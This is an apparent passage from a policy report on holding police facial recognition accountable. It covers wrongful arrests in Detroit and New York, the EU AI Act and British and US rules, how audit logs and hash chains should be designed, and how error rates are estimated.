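- Sign-off: two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. Before an arrest or warrant request, the investigator also needs written approval from two commanding officers.
- Disclosure: the reports must show the original picture and any edits, list its defects, and give the dates of all other photographs of the same person in the database. The lead report must accompany any warrant request.
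- Line-ups: only people who saw the suspect in person may take part. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time, and police record the session where possible. A facial recognition lead alone cannot justify holding a line-up.
- Arrests: police need independent, reliable evidence beyond a facial recognition lead, even when a witness has also picked the person from a line-up.

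The last rule is probably the most important, because a match and a line-up are not two independent pieces of evidence. More sign-offs alone might not have been enough. The September 2019 policy already required two levels of review, and officials said it would have prevented Williams's arrest, but the ACLU refers to several more recent false arrests in Detroit.

The settlement also required the department's Civil Rights Division to review past cases within 180 days. Using a log of searches that began in February 2017, the division had to find every case up to 10 August 2023 in which a facial recognition lead preceded an arrest or a warrant. Reviewers had to record for each case whether police held a line-up and what independent evidence they had. If police had no independent evidence, the department had to notify the prosecutor.

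This closes the gap in the 2019 policy, and was possible only because someone had kept the log. But the department reviews itself, and the agreement does not require it to publish the results or tell the people it arrested.

The department must keep its audit trail of searches for at least one year, but Williams sued more than two years after the search. Log entries must include the user, date, case number and reason, but need not include the candidates or their scores. The lead form records how many images the search returned, though not who else was on the list.

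The police board receives weekly figures on searches and leads, and an annual report that must cover relevant lawsuits. The court can enforce the agreement for four years, until June 2028, and the city may not weaken the new protections during that time. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit* still lists the case as ongoing. An outside body can therefore demand an account from Detroit police and act on it. However, only the parties to the case can ask the court to enforce the agreement, so anyone else whom police wrongly arrest would have to start a new lawsuit.

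### Pictures that nobody answers for

In Detroit it was at least clear who held the photographs, but it is much less clear when a company gathers pictures from the internet. Clearview AI built its search database by scraping billions of pictures from websites and social media. For example, someone takes a picture at a school event, someone else posts it, a website hosts it and Clearview copies it. None of them needs to ask the person in the picture, and none knows which police force will search it years later.

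About 3,000 US police departments, roughly one in six, use Clearview, according to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*. The company has partly answered for its data collection by giving up 23% of its ownership in a US lawsuit. The penalty is substantial, but it is an odd form of accountability because the stake is worth more if Clearview's business grows. It also doesn't ensure that people in the database are told when police search it.

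Training pictures raise a similar problem. Cooper and colleagues point out that developers who reuse a trained model can inherit gaps in its training data without being able to inspect them. A police force might then ask its vendor which faces the software was trained on and find that the vendor does not know. The force could refuse to buy the software, but it could not question whoever collected the pictures.

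### Searches through another agency

Rules for one agency do little if its officers can ask another agency to run the search. New York's police department lets its staff search only its own collection of arrest and parole photographs, unless a senior official approves an exception. In June 2024 a detective was looking for a man accused of throwing a rock during a protest at Columbia University. A fire marshal from the city's fire department ran a photograph through Clearview and emailed the results.

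*Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter from public defenders at the Legal Aid Society to the police inspector general, quotes the emails. The marshal wrote that the search "came back to this guy who graduated from Ossining High School in 2022" and offered to get a driving licence photograph if the detective could find a name. The detective sent one, and the marshal replied "Bingo". The man was Zuhdi Ahmed, a student, and the pictures used to identify him were taken at a school formal, a school play and his graduation.

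The failure in Ahmed's case was that two public employees got around a limit on whom the police may search for and how. The detective could have asked for an exception, and the marshal could have refused to run the search. Williams's case involved mistaken identity, but these accounts do not present Ahmed's that way.

A court held the agencies partly to account. In a June 2025 ruling, Judge Valentina Morales found that the steps in the emails clearly broke police policy and that the fire department had done "what the NYPD could not". The court dismissed the case against Ahmed, but neither Legal Aid nor Biometric Update reports any consequence for the detective, the marshal or their superiors. The evidence came from an email chain in a criminal case, so without a prosecution the search might well have stayed unknown.

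Detroit's request to the state police was different because it was open and routine, but it split responsibility in a similar way. The examiner left further investigation to Detroit, and Detroit relied on a comparison it had not repeated. Under the settlement, a supervisor in Detroit must now approve any request to the state, and outside agencies need a formal agreement before Detroit will run searches for them.

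### From a match to an investigation

The arrest of Trevis Williams in New York in 2025 involved both problems, a search by a second unit and a weak investigation afterwards. (He has no reported connection to Robert Williams.) A detective investigating a public lewdness case sent a video to the police department's Facial Identification Section, which found no match. A few hours later, the detective recorded a possible match. According to Legal Aid, department records show that it came from the Special Activities Unit in the Intelligence Division.

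Legal Aid does not know how the second unit found a match after the first had found none. The unit may have edited the picture or searched a different collection. According to the letter, it has not disclosed its methods even in criminal cases that depend on its matches. After the specialist section reported "no match", the detective should have been more cautious about a later hit, or at least asked what had changed.

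Police arrested Trevis Williams although he did not fit the victim's physical description of the perpetrator. Legal Aid says the arrest rested on a facial recognition match and an unduly suggestive identification procedure. The detective had the description and could have prevented the arrest, as could any supervisor who compared it with Williams.

Police officials told reporters that facial recognition is an important tool and never the sole cause for an arrest, according to Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD's use of facial recognition* (2025). That may be literally true here, because there was also a witness identification, and it was true of Robert Williams's arrest as well. They did not say who had to decide whether the other evidence was independent of the match. The city's Department of Investigation, which houses the police inspector general, said in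 August 2025 that it was reviewing Legal Aid's letter, and an inspector general's report followed in 2026.

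## Which records and checks does the law require?

The Detroit settlement binds one police department for four years. Laws cover many more searches, and most of the duties they impose require either a specific step or a specific result. If the law requires police to test software for bias, a force complies by running the test, even if the test reveals bias. But a force could run every available test and still break a law requiring software that misidentifies no group more often than another.

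A regulator can usually check from the paperwork whether a step was taken. To check a result, someone has to decide what level of performance is acceptable and then measure what the system does. Lawmakers have mostly avoided setting a numerical standard.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes its definitions. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses it. In police facial recognition, the vendor is normally the provider and the police force is the deployer. Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing them with a database. This includes live scanning and searches of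 stored images, but not a phone checking its owner's face.

Almost none of the Act's duties on records and testing apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of its Digital Omnibus package. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) brought the delay into force on 27 July 2026. For remote biometric identification and the other high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027. Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

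Even then, many systems will be exempt for a while. If a vendor lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date, it may keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A police force that buys an existing model in early 2028 could therefore use it for more than two years before the duties apply. They might never apply to a shop using the same unchanged model, though data protection law would still cover both the shop and the police force. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, which is true of the general rules but not of older police software.

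The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Nobody may build a face database by untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage, which is how Clearview AI built its collection. Police may scan faces live in public places only to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. The country must first pass a law allowing such scans, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use, in advance unless the case is urgent. *Recital 36*, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that two national authorities should be told of every live use and should report to the European Commission each year.

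These rules limit when police may use facial recognition at all, so they do not fit neatly under either steps or results. They would probably rule out much of the London police's use of live facial recognition in crime hotspots.

The delayed duties fit the two types better:

| Article of the AI Act | Step to take | Result to reach |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Vendor identifies foreseeable risks, tests the system and repeats this throughout its life | Remaining risk must be acceptable, in the vendor's judgement |
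| 10, data governance | Vendor records where its data came from and examines it for bias | Data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible |
| 11, technical documentation | Vendor writes it before sale and keeps it up to date | None |
| 12, logging | Vendor builds in automatic recording of events | Logs must make the system's working traceable to an appropriate degree |
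| 14, human oversight | Two people confirm an identification before anyone acts on it | People must be able to override or stop the system |
| 15, accuracy | Vendor declares accuracy levels in the instructions | Accuracy must be "appropriate" and consistent |
| 19 and 26, log retention | Vendor and user each keep the logs they control for at least six months | None |
| 26, use | User trains staff, monitors the system, records each retrospective search and reports yearly | No decision that harms someone legally may rest on a retrospective match alone |
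| 27, impact assessment | Public body assesses effects on fundamental rights before first use | None |

The results column requires less than it appears to, because "acceptable", "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" all leave the standard open, and the vendor makes the first judgement on each. There is a decent reason not to set a single legal limit on errors, which would mean little unless lawmakers also fixed the threshold, the gallery size and the kind of image. But without any limit, a regulator who thinks a system is too inaccurate will have to argue about what a word like "acceptable" means.

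### What the European log must hold

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, logs must help people spot situations in which a system becomes risky, follow its performance after sale, and monitor its use. Remote biometric identification also has a minimum list. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, an online copy of the same provision, gives all four items:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended
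- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

In the Robert Williams case, a log with these four items would have recorded the Michigan database, the still from the shop, and the names of the examiner and her reviewer. It need not have recorded the candidate lists, which held some of the best reasons to doubt the match. The four items also leave out the threshold and the similarity scores. A regulator could argue that the broader duty of traceability covers them, but a vendor whose system logged only the minimum would have a reasonable defence.

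Keeping input data only for matches makes more sense for live cameras, which would otherwise store every passer-by's face. It is a weakness for retrospective searches. For example, the picture behind the failed first search in Trevis Williams's case would help anyone investigating how a second unit got a match.

Six months is also short. A log kept only that long could have been deleted long before Robert Williams sued. But six months is the minimum, and the European Commission's *Article 26*, the official text of the users' duties, requires a period that suits the system's purpose. The article also requires users to document each retrospective search in the police file, which may well outlast the log.

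A 2016 EU directive on police data already requires automated systems to log who consulted personal data, when, and with what justification. Police searches in the EU must therefore still be logged during the delay, although the directive contains nothing about matches or verifiers.

### Two people, one judge and some exceptions

Under *Article 14*, nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The separation matters because two people also backed the lead in the Robert Williams case. Whether double checks catch mistakes is an empirical question. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities where the requirement is considered disproportionate. The Act's strictest human check may therefore apply to a shopping centre but not to the police.

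The rules for retrospective searches have a similar gap. When police use facial recognition to search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must ask a judge or an administrative authority for permission, within 48 hours at the latest. If permission is refused, they must stop and delete the data. But they need no permission for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on objective facts linked to the offence. That seems to describe the most common police search, in which officers have footage of an unknown thief and want a name. The search that produced Robert Williams's name would probably have been exempt.

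The ban on decisions that rest solely on a match might not have protected him either. Detroit detectives also had a line-up, and the Act does not explicitly require the other evidence to be independent of the match, as Detroit's settlement now does. A court might read that requirement into the rule, but a detective reading it literally could conclude that the other evidence need not be independent.

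Police must show the file entry for a search to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and to the data protection authority if either asks. They must also send both authorities an annual report. They may withhold sensitive operational data from both the entry and the report. The Act defines this as data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Under the 2026 amendments, equality bodies can also use the Act's powers to get documents by asking the market surveillance authority, which may in turn ask the vendor or the police.

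A user must report serious incidents to the vendor and the authorities. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a wrongful arrest might count. Fines for breaking the duties can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. But each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so a vendor may face a large fine in a country where the police force faces none.

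The 2026 amendments made it easier to test whether software treats ethnic groups differently. Such testing usually requires data on people's ethnicity, which European law protects strictly. The new Article 4a lets users as well as vendors process such data when it is strictly necessary for detecting bias, provided they secure it, do not pass it on and delete it afterwards. The article does not require users to do this.

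### Britain's logging and equality duties

Britain has no statute on facial recognition. Police rely on their general powers and must follow data protection, equality and human rights law.

| British law | Step to take | Result to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Act 2018, section 35 | Have a written policy covering the use of biometric data | Without consent, the use must be strictly necessary for law enforcement |
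| Same Act, section 62 | Log when staff collect, alter, consult, disclose, combine or erase personal data | None |
| Same Act, section 64 | Assess the impact on people before starting a high-risk use | None |
| Equality Act 2010, section 149 | Have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality | None |
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 8 | Have clear, public rules | Any interference with private life must be proportionate |

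Section 62 came from the 2016 EU directive, so it originally required logs to show the justification for consulting or disclosing data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed that requirement. Police must still log the date and time and, as far as possible, the identity of the person who consulted the data. Ministers argued that recording a justification took up officers' time and helped catch few wrongdoers, because anyone who looked up a neighbour or an ex-partner was unlikely to enter the real reason.

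That is partly right, but a false reason is still useful evidence. If an officer enters the number of a burglary case and the burglary file contains no sign of a search, an auditor has a discrepancy to ask about. If the record gives only a name and a time, the auditor must first work out which investigation the search might have belonged to. A written reason also helps with honest mistakes, such as running a search for an offence too minor for the force's own policy. The British statute no longer requires reasons, though individual forces still can, and Detroit's settlement does.

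The impact assessment in section 64 must describe the planned use, the risks to people's rights and the measures to deal with them. Parliament did not say what level of risk is too high. If the planned use would pose a serious risk without those measures, the force must consult the data protection regulator before starting.

### What *Bridges* decided

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police after its live facial recognition cameras scanned crowds near him in 2017 and 2018. He lost in the High Court, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of five grounds.

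The judges found that the force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to set up the cameras. The interference with Bridges's private life was therefore not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 requires. The data protection impact assessment was also inadequate, because the force had wrongly assumed that there was no breach of Article 8 to address. A British court can examine whether a force took a required step properly, so a completed form is not always enough.

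The equality ground matters most for accountability by design. The force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent testing, that the software had no unacceptable racial or gender bias. A police witness saw no sign of bias in the force's figures on the people its cameras had flagged. But the system had immediately deleted the data of everyone else, so nobody knew the make-up of the crowd. If half the false alerts involved women, for example, that could be fair or very unfair depending on how many women had walked past the cameras.

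The judges found the vendor's secrecy about its training data understandable, but held that it did not excuse the force, because a public authority cannot delegate its equality duty. They also rejected the argument that having an officer check each alert was a sufficient safeguard, since people make identification mistakes too.

The court described the equality duty as one of process, not outcome, and did not find that the software was biased. It defended such duties by saying that good processes tend to produce better decisions and help make public bodies accountable. A force that ran no test would therefore have broken the duty even if its software were perfectly fair. A force using the same software as in this case might have met the duty if it had commissioned a careful test, found a modest difference between groups and given it serious thought.

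The practical effect was still considerable, because a buyer in Britain now has a legal reason to demand test results, and a vendor who refuses to cooperate is harder to buy from. Computer Weekly reported the government's view that police forces now meet the equality duty because the algorithms have been independently tested. That may be correct, but it is the government's own assessment, and the next big case did not test it.

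### The 2026 challenge to the Metropolitan Police

Shaun Thompson, the man officers held despite his identity documents, brought that case with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. According to the High Court of Justice's press summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), cameras near London Bridge matched Thompson in February 2024 to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers asked Thompson for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him when he declined.

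On 21 April 2026 two judges dismissed the claim, which concerned only the policy that the Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024, almost seven months after the stop. The judges therefore did not rule on whether the stop was lawful. Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy still gave officers too much choice over where, why and against whom to use the cameras, but not that live facial recognition was unlawful in principle.

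The policy permits live cameras in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important sites, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior authorisation. Before every deployment, officers must assess proportionality, including the risk of discouraging lawful protest. The claimants objected that police could choose hotspots partly from "operational experience". The judges interpreted this as the organisation's accumulated evidence, which officers must use alongside crime data, and said this was very different from relying on one officer's hunch.

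This is a reasonable answer to the problem in *Bridges*, where there were barely any rules on people and places. But the judges were applying a modest test of whether the rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary choices. A policy can pass that test and still allow a great deal of scanning, as long as it sets out when scanning is allowed.

The case was narrow. The judges refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy could cover and how effective the cameras were, because neither question bore on whether the policy was lawful. The claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality or bring a claim under the equality duty. Page (2026) comments in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The ruling is good evidence that the force has proper rules for deployment, but it provides almost none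 about how often the system is wrong or about whom. Big Brother Watch has been raising money for an appeal, according to its *Facial recognition fight* page.

### What Britain plans to change

The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) ran from 4 December 2025 to February 2026. The government replied on 4 November 2026. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), ministers commit to a statute with specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies. They also plan an independent oversight body that would take over and expand the work of existing watchdogs.

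According to the accompanying Home Office announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the body would advise on standards and scrutinise forces, and in extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. This power would provide the outside enforcement that Leslie's four measures lack. The government also promises a legal code of practice for police and a separate one for businesses such as shops.

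Two of the promises are weaker than they sound. Police could use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area", but in a large city that is nearly always possible. All technology would need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, but the announcement sets no maximum difference between groups. As described, the promise requires testing but no particular result, although the new codes could add a limit.

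None of this is law yet. William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), dated 17 November, but was still waiting for the government to put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. He asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards would be in the statute and which only in the code, how the rules would be enforced against businesses, and whether the new body would have enough money. The question about money may matter most, because a regulator with the power to inspect every force would change less than the announcement suggests if it had only enough staff to inspect two a year.

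### American rules: from publishing a policy to passing a test

The United States has no single national statute on police facial recognition, so duties depend heavily on where the search happens and who runs it.

| American rule | Step to take | Result to reach |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's POST Act, 2020 | Publish a policy for each surveillance tool and invite comments | None |
| Virginia's police statute, 2022 | Log every query and publish yearly figures | 98% true positives in a federal test, with minimal differences between groups |
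| Washington State's statute, 2020 | Let outsiders test the software, and train its users | Vendor must act on material unfair differences, if it accepts the findings |
| White House memorandum on federal AI, 2025 | Test, assess impact, monitor and train staff | Agency must stop a high-impact use that falls short, unless it grants a waiver |
| Rite Aid order, 2023 | Test before any future use and at least yearly after that | Company must stop if it cannot control the risks to customers |

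New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act is the clearest example of a law that prescribes procedures. The police department must publish a draft policy at least 90 days before it uses a new surveillance tool, and the public has 45 days to comment. The policy must describe the tool, the rules for its use, how long the department keeps data, who else can get it, and any potentially unequal effects on protected groups. The city's inspector general for the police audits compliance every year.

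The Act does not let the public or the council veto a tool, and a department that published a bad policy would still comply with it. The Act covers only the police department, so it does not apply to the fire marshal who searched Clearview for a detective.

Virginia went further than most by writing an accuracy threshold into law. Local police may use only software that has scored at least 98% true positives on relevant images in a NIST evaluation, with minimal variation by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. They must log each user's complete query history and publish how many searches produced candidates and how many produced leads. They cannot use a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a warrant, a rule that would have made the warrant request for Robert Williams much harder to write.

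The 98% requirement is less strict than it looks because it covers only true positives, and software can reach a high true positive rate by flagging nearly everyone. NIST's tests also report false positives, but the statute sets no limit on them and does not require police to use the threshold at which the software scored 98%. Regulating false positives would have better protected people from wrongful arrest.

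Washington State addressed the secrecy that troubled the judges in *Bridges*. An agency must require its vendor to provide technical access so that independent testers can check for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups. If they find a material difference, the vendor has 90 days to develop and carry out a plan to reduce it. But this duty starts only if the vendor, acting reasonably, accepts that the test was valid, which weakens the requirement.

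The main rules for federal immigration agents come from inside the government. Agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph someone's face and search government databases. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, a category that normally includes identifying people by their faces in public places. Agencies must test such a system and assess its impact before use, then monitor it, train its operators, and give people a way to challenge its effects where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these practices, and the memorandum would give a person whom the app misidentifies little basis for a lawsuit. According to a Homeland Security document that the news site 404 Media published in 2025, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens.

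The Rite Aid order arose from the pharmacy chain's use of facial recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, that staff followed, searched or publicly accused customers because of them, and that the company had not tested its accuracy before using it. In one incident, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

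The Commission relied on a general ban on unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. No statute specifically required Rite Aid to test its software, but its failure to do so was evidence that it had treated customers unfairly. In its December 2023 settlement, Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the images and any algorithms it had built from them. If it used the technology again, it would have to tell customers when it added them to a database and investigate their complaints.

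This approach can address harms that no rule covers, but it does so late, in this case more than ten years after the first cameras. The order also binds only Rite Aid, which closed its last shops in 2025. Other retailers can take it as a warning, but it lacks the force of a regulation.

### Voluntary standards

Standards bodies have written more detailed instructions than most legislatures have. BS 9347, a 2024 code of practice from the British Standards Institution, covers the ethical use of facial recognition in video surveillance. The international ISO/IEC 19795 series sets out how to measure and report biometric error rates. Both are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them.

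Standards will matter more in the EU, where a vendor who follows an officially recognised standard for the AI Act can presume that its system meets the matching legal duty. The vendor may then be able to assess its own facial recognition software without an outside examiner. Technical committees may therefore largely decide what "appropriate accuracy" means in practice. Lawmakers gave the committees' delays as one reason for moving the start date to December 2027.

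## What can an activity log show?

Many police forces must now log their searches, but few laws specify what an entry should contain. The EU's minimum list leaves out the threshold and the similarity scores. A good log lets someone who was not there work out, months later, why the software returned a particular person and who decided to act on the result.

### What to record about one search

An entry needs about ten fields. Each answers a question that an auditor, a defence lawyer or an arrested person might ask later.

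| Field | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| User | Who ran the search, and did they have the training and authority to do so? |
| Time | Did the search come before or after a witness picked someone out? |
| Case number | Was there a real investigation, and does its file mention the search? |
| Stated reason | Did the offence qualify under the force's own policy? |
| Probe image and any edits | Was the picture good enough, and did an edit change the face? |
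| Gallery and algorithm version | Whose pictures did the software search, and can someone repeat the search? |
| Threshold | Would a stricter setting have returned nobody? |
| Candidate list with scores | Who else looked similar, and how close were they? |
| Each reviewer's decision | Did the reviewers agree, and what had each of them seen? |
| What police did next | Did an arrest follow, on what other evidence, and was it the right person? |

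The log should keep both the original probe image and the version staff searched with. In 2022 New York's police inspector general could not audit the NYPD's searches, partly because staff had altered the pictures they received, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*. The department's current policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), allows only cropping, rotation and brightness correction. Without the original, nobody can check whether an edit stayed within those limits. In London, staff must record how they composed each probe image, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* for retrospective searches.

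The versions matter because vendors update their software and police add and remove pictures. If an auditor repeats an old search and gets a different list, the log should show whether the algorithm or the gallery has changed since. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether an ordinary update or a false entry caused the difference.

Even logged scores can mislead. A person walking towards a live camera appears in many video frames, and each frame can get its own score. Some systems log the first score above the threshold, and others log the highest. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a US forensic science body, warns that a log of first scores cannot show what a stricter threshold would have done. Suppose the threshold is 0.64, the first frame scores 0.66, and a later, clearer frame would have scored 0.75. An auditor who saw only the 0.66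 would wrongly conclude that a threshold of 0.70 would have prevented the alert.

A live log should also identify the watchlist picture behind each alert, because this can reveal a fault that no single alert would show. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) describes how a South Wales officer carried out a review and found that a number of the false alerts for women came mainly from two people on the watchlist. The vendor calls such a person a "lamb", someone whose features are so generic that they match many strangers. OSAC recommends systems that let staff set a separate threshold for each person on the watchlist. A force with that feature and a good log could raise the threshold for those two people alone.

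The log should record each reviewer's decision as well as the final one. In New York, a possible match goes to other trained investigators and then to a supervisor. If they disagree, the supervisor tells staff to keep investigating. A log that recorded only the supervisor's eventual approval would leave out the earlier doubts.

New York's policy covers several of the ten fields. Each request must include a case number and a probe image, and the investigator must document that the search has an authorised purpose. The policy describes a match report that contains the probe image and a warning that a match alone does not justify an arrest, but it does not list the scores, the threshold or the other candidates among the report's contents. In a case like Robert Williams's, a defence lawyer with only that report would not learn that the software had ranked eight other pictures above the client's.

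### How to detect changes

A log is weak evidence if someone can secretly edit it after a complaint. Hash chains make such edits detectable. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different hash. With a good method, it is impractical to find other data with the same hash.

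In a chained log, the program computes each entry's hash from the entry's own content and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose an officer searches at a threshold of 0.70 although the force requires 0.90, and someone later changes the log to hide this. The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash after the change |
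|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officer A, threshold 0.90 | 3f1a | 3f1a |
| 2 | Officer B, threshold 0.90 | 07cc | 07cc |
| 3 | Officer C, threshold 0.70, changed to 0.90 | c27e | 51b0 |
| 4 | Officer A, threshold 0.90 | 9d44 | e8f3 |
| 5 | Officer D, threshold 0.90 | 60ab | 1c97 |

To check the log, an auditor starts at entry 1 and recomputes every hash. The hashes for entries 1 and 2 match the stored values. Entry 3 now gives 51b0, but the stored value is c27e, so the auditor knows something has changed.

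The forger could replace the stored c27e with 51b0. But the program used c27e to compute the hash of entry 4, so entry 4 would then fail the check. Correcting entry 4 would make entry 5 fail, and so on to the end of the log. Removing an entry from the middle would also make the next entry fail.

However, anyone who controls the whole log can quickly recompute every hash from entry 3 onwards, producing a consistent chain with a false entry in it. The force can prevent this by giving someone outside it a copy of the latest hash. If a regulator had received 60ab after the fifth search, a rewritten chain ending in 1c97 would not match it.

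Sending the regulator a hash of the log costs little and protects privacy, because the regulator can learn practically nothing from the hash about whose face police searched for. But it protects only the entries made before the last hash was sent. A force that sends a hash once a week has up to a week to rewrite its newest entries.

Hashes also help with deletion. The Metropolitan Police must delete a probe image from its search system within 31 days if the search found no viable match and no further searching is needed. Deleting an image stored in the chained log would break the chain, so the log can store the image's hash instead. If a copy of the image survives in the case file, an auditor can use the hash to check whether it is the one staff searched with.

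A chain cannot reveal a search that nobody logged. If an officer gets a sixth search done on another agency's system, entries 1 to 5 still fit together. The fire marshal's Clearview search for a New York detective, for example, would leave the police department's own chain intact. According to Particle News' *City watchdog urged to probe NYPD facial recognition after wrongful arrest*, Legal Aid alleges a wider practice in which the department's Special Activities Unit avoids required documentation and relies on other agencies for searches.

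A force can stop people from skipping the log on its own system by having the software write an entry before it displays results. To find searches on other systems, an auditor has to compare separate records, such as the vendor's count of searches, the other agency's log, and case files that mention a match.

A chain also cannot show that an entry was true when it was written. If an officer invents a reason for a search, the chain proves only that nobody has changed the entry since.

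### Forty arrests

Suppose a force has a complete log that nobody has altered. It shows 40 arrests that followed searches. Later evidence has confirmed that 25 were of the right person and shown that 2 were of the wrong person. The other 13 are unresolved. (These numbers are illustrative.)

The share of wrong arrests depends on the 13:

- If all 13 were right, 2 of the 40 arrests were wrong, or 5%.
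- If all 13 were wrong, 15 of the 40 arrests were wrong, or 37.5%.

The log alone cannot narrow this range. It can show that police arrested a man after a search, which picture led them to him and who approved the match, but not whether he was the person in the picture. Finding that out requires other evidence, such as an alibi, fingerprints or a better recording.

Dropping the unresolved cases and dividing 2 by 27 gives 7.4%, but this is correct only if the unresolved arrests resemble the resolved ones, and they may not. Prosecutors sometimes drop a weak case without finding out who committed the crime, so mistaken arrests could be more common among the 13. On the other hand, some of the 13 may be recent arrests still awaiting trial. The figure of 25 also depends on what the force counts as confirmation. If it counts every guilty plea, for example, a few of those arrests may be wrong too.

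Settling an unresolved case narrows the range by 2.5 percentage points. Particle News reports that the charges against Trevis Williams ended after phone data indicated that he was elsewhere. In The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, his lawyer said that the prosecution continued even after the defence said it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. A log would have shown how police came to suspect him, but his phone records were needed to show that they had the wrong man.

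Counts of known mistakes are therefore minimums. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. Legal Aid, which works in one city, has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the last five years, according to The Chief. The two counts may use different definitions, but it seems more likely that mistakes come to light where somebody looks for them than that one group of public defenders has come across most of the country's cases.

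A live alert can also remain unresolved if an officer judges it correct but never confirms the person's identity. OSAC advises police to record such an alert as unconfirmed. By that rule, 11 of the 12 alerts at Oxford Circus in July 2026 were correct and one was unconfirmed, so the share of false alerts was either zero or about 8%. Officers can also dismiss a correct alert by mistake, which makes the software seem less accurate than it is.

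### Missed matches

The 40 arrests also leave out everyone the software failed to find. In the first half of 2025, the Metropolitan Police ran 7,745 retrospective searches and passed 3,147 matches to investigators. At least 4,598 searches therefore produced no match that staff passed on. In some, the person had no picture in the gallery. In others, the picture may have been there, but the software ranked it too low or the operator rejected it. A log entry that records only "no match" doesn't show which of these happened.

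An auditor could separate these cases to some extent. When police later identify a suspect by other means, the auditor can check whether that person was in the gallery at the time of the search. To repeat the search, the auditor would have to look for the probe image in the case file, because the search system should have deleted its copy.

Live cameras leave even less to work with, because a wanted person whom the system misses leaves no entry at all.

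### Why deletion hides errors

Immediate deletion is an important safeguard because it stops police from using the system's data to build a list of everyone who visited a clinic or joined a march. But it also removes the data needed to work out whom the system scanned and whom it missed.

In South Wales, the officer's review covered 290 alerts from 2017 and 2018, of which 208 were false. Men set off 188 of the alerts, and 124 of those (66%) were false. Women set off 102, and 84 of those (82%) were false. This difference looks like bias against women.

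But as the Court of Appeal recognised, nobody can judge that without knowing how many men and women walked past the cameras. Suppose 100,000 people did:

| Crowd | Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 men and 50,000 women | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| 80,000 men and 20,000 women | 0.16% | 0.42% |

With the same alerts, men have a worse rate than women in the evenly split crowd, but women's rate is nearly three times as bad as men's in the mostly male crowd. The rates would be equal if women made up about 40% of the crowd.

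More recent figures from London have the same gap. The BBC reported that eight of the ten false alerts in the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The force replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant.

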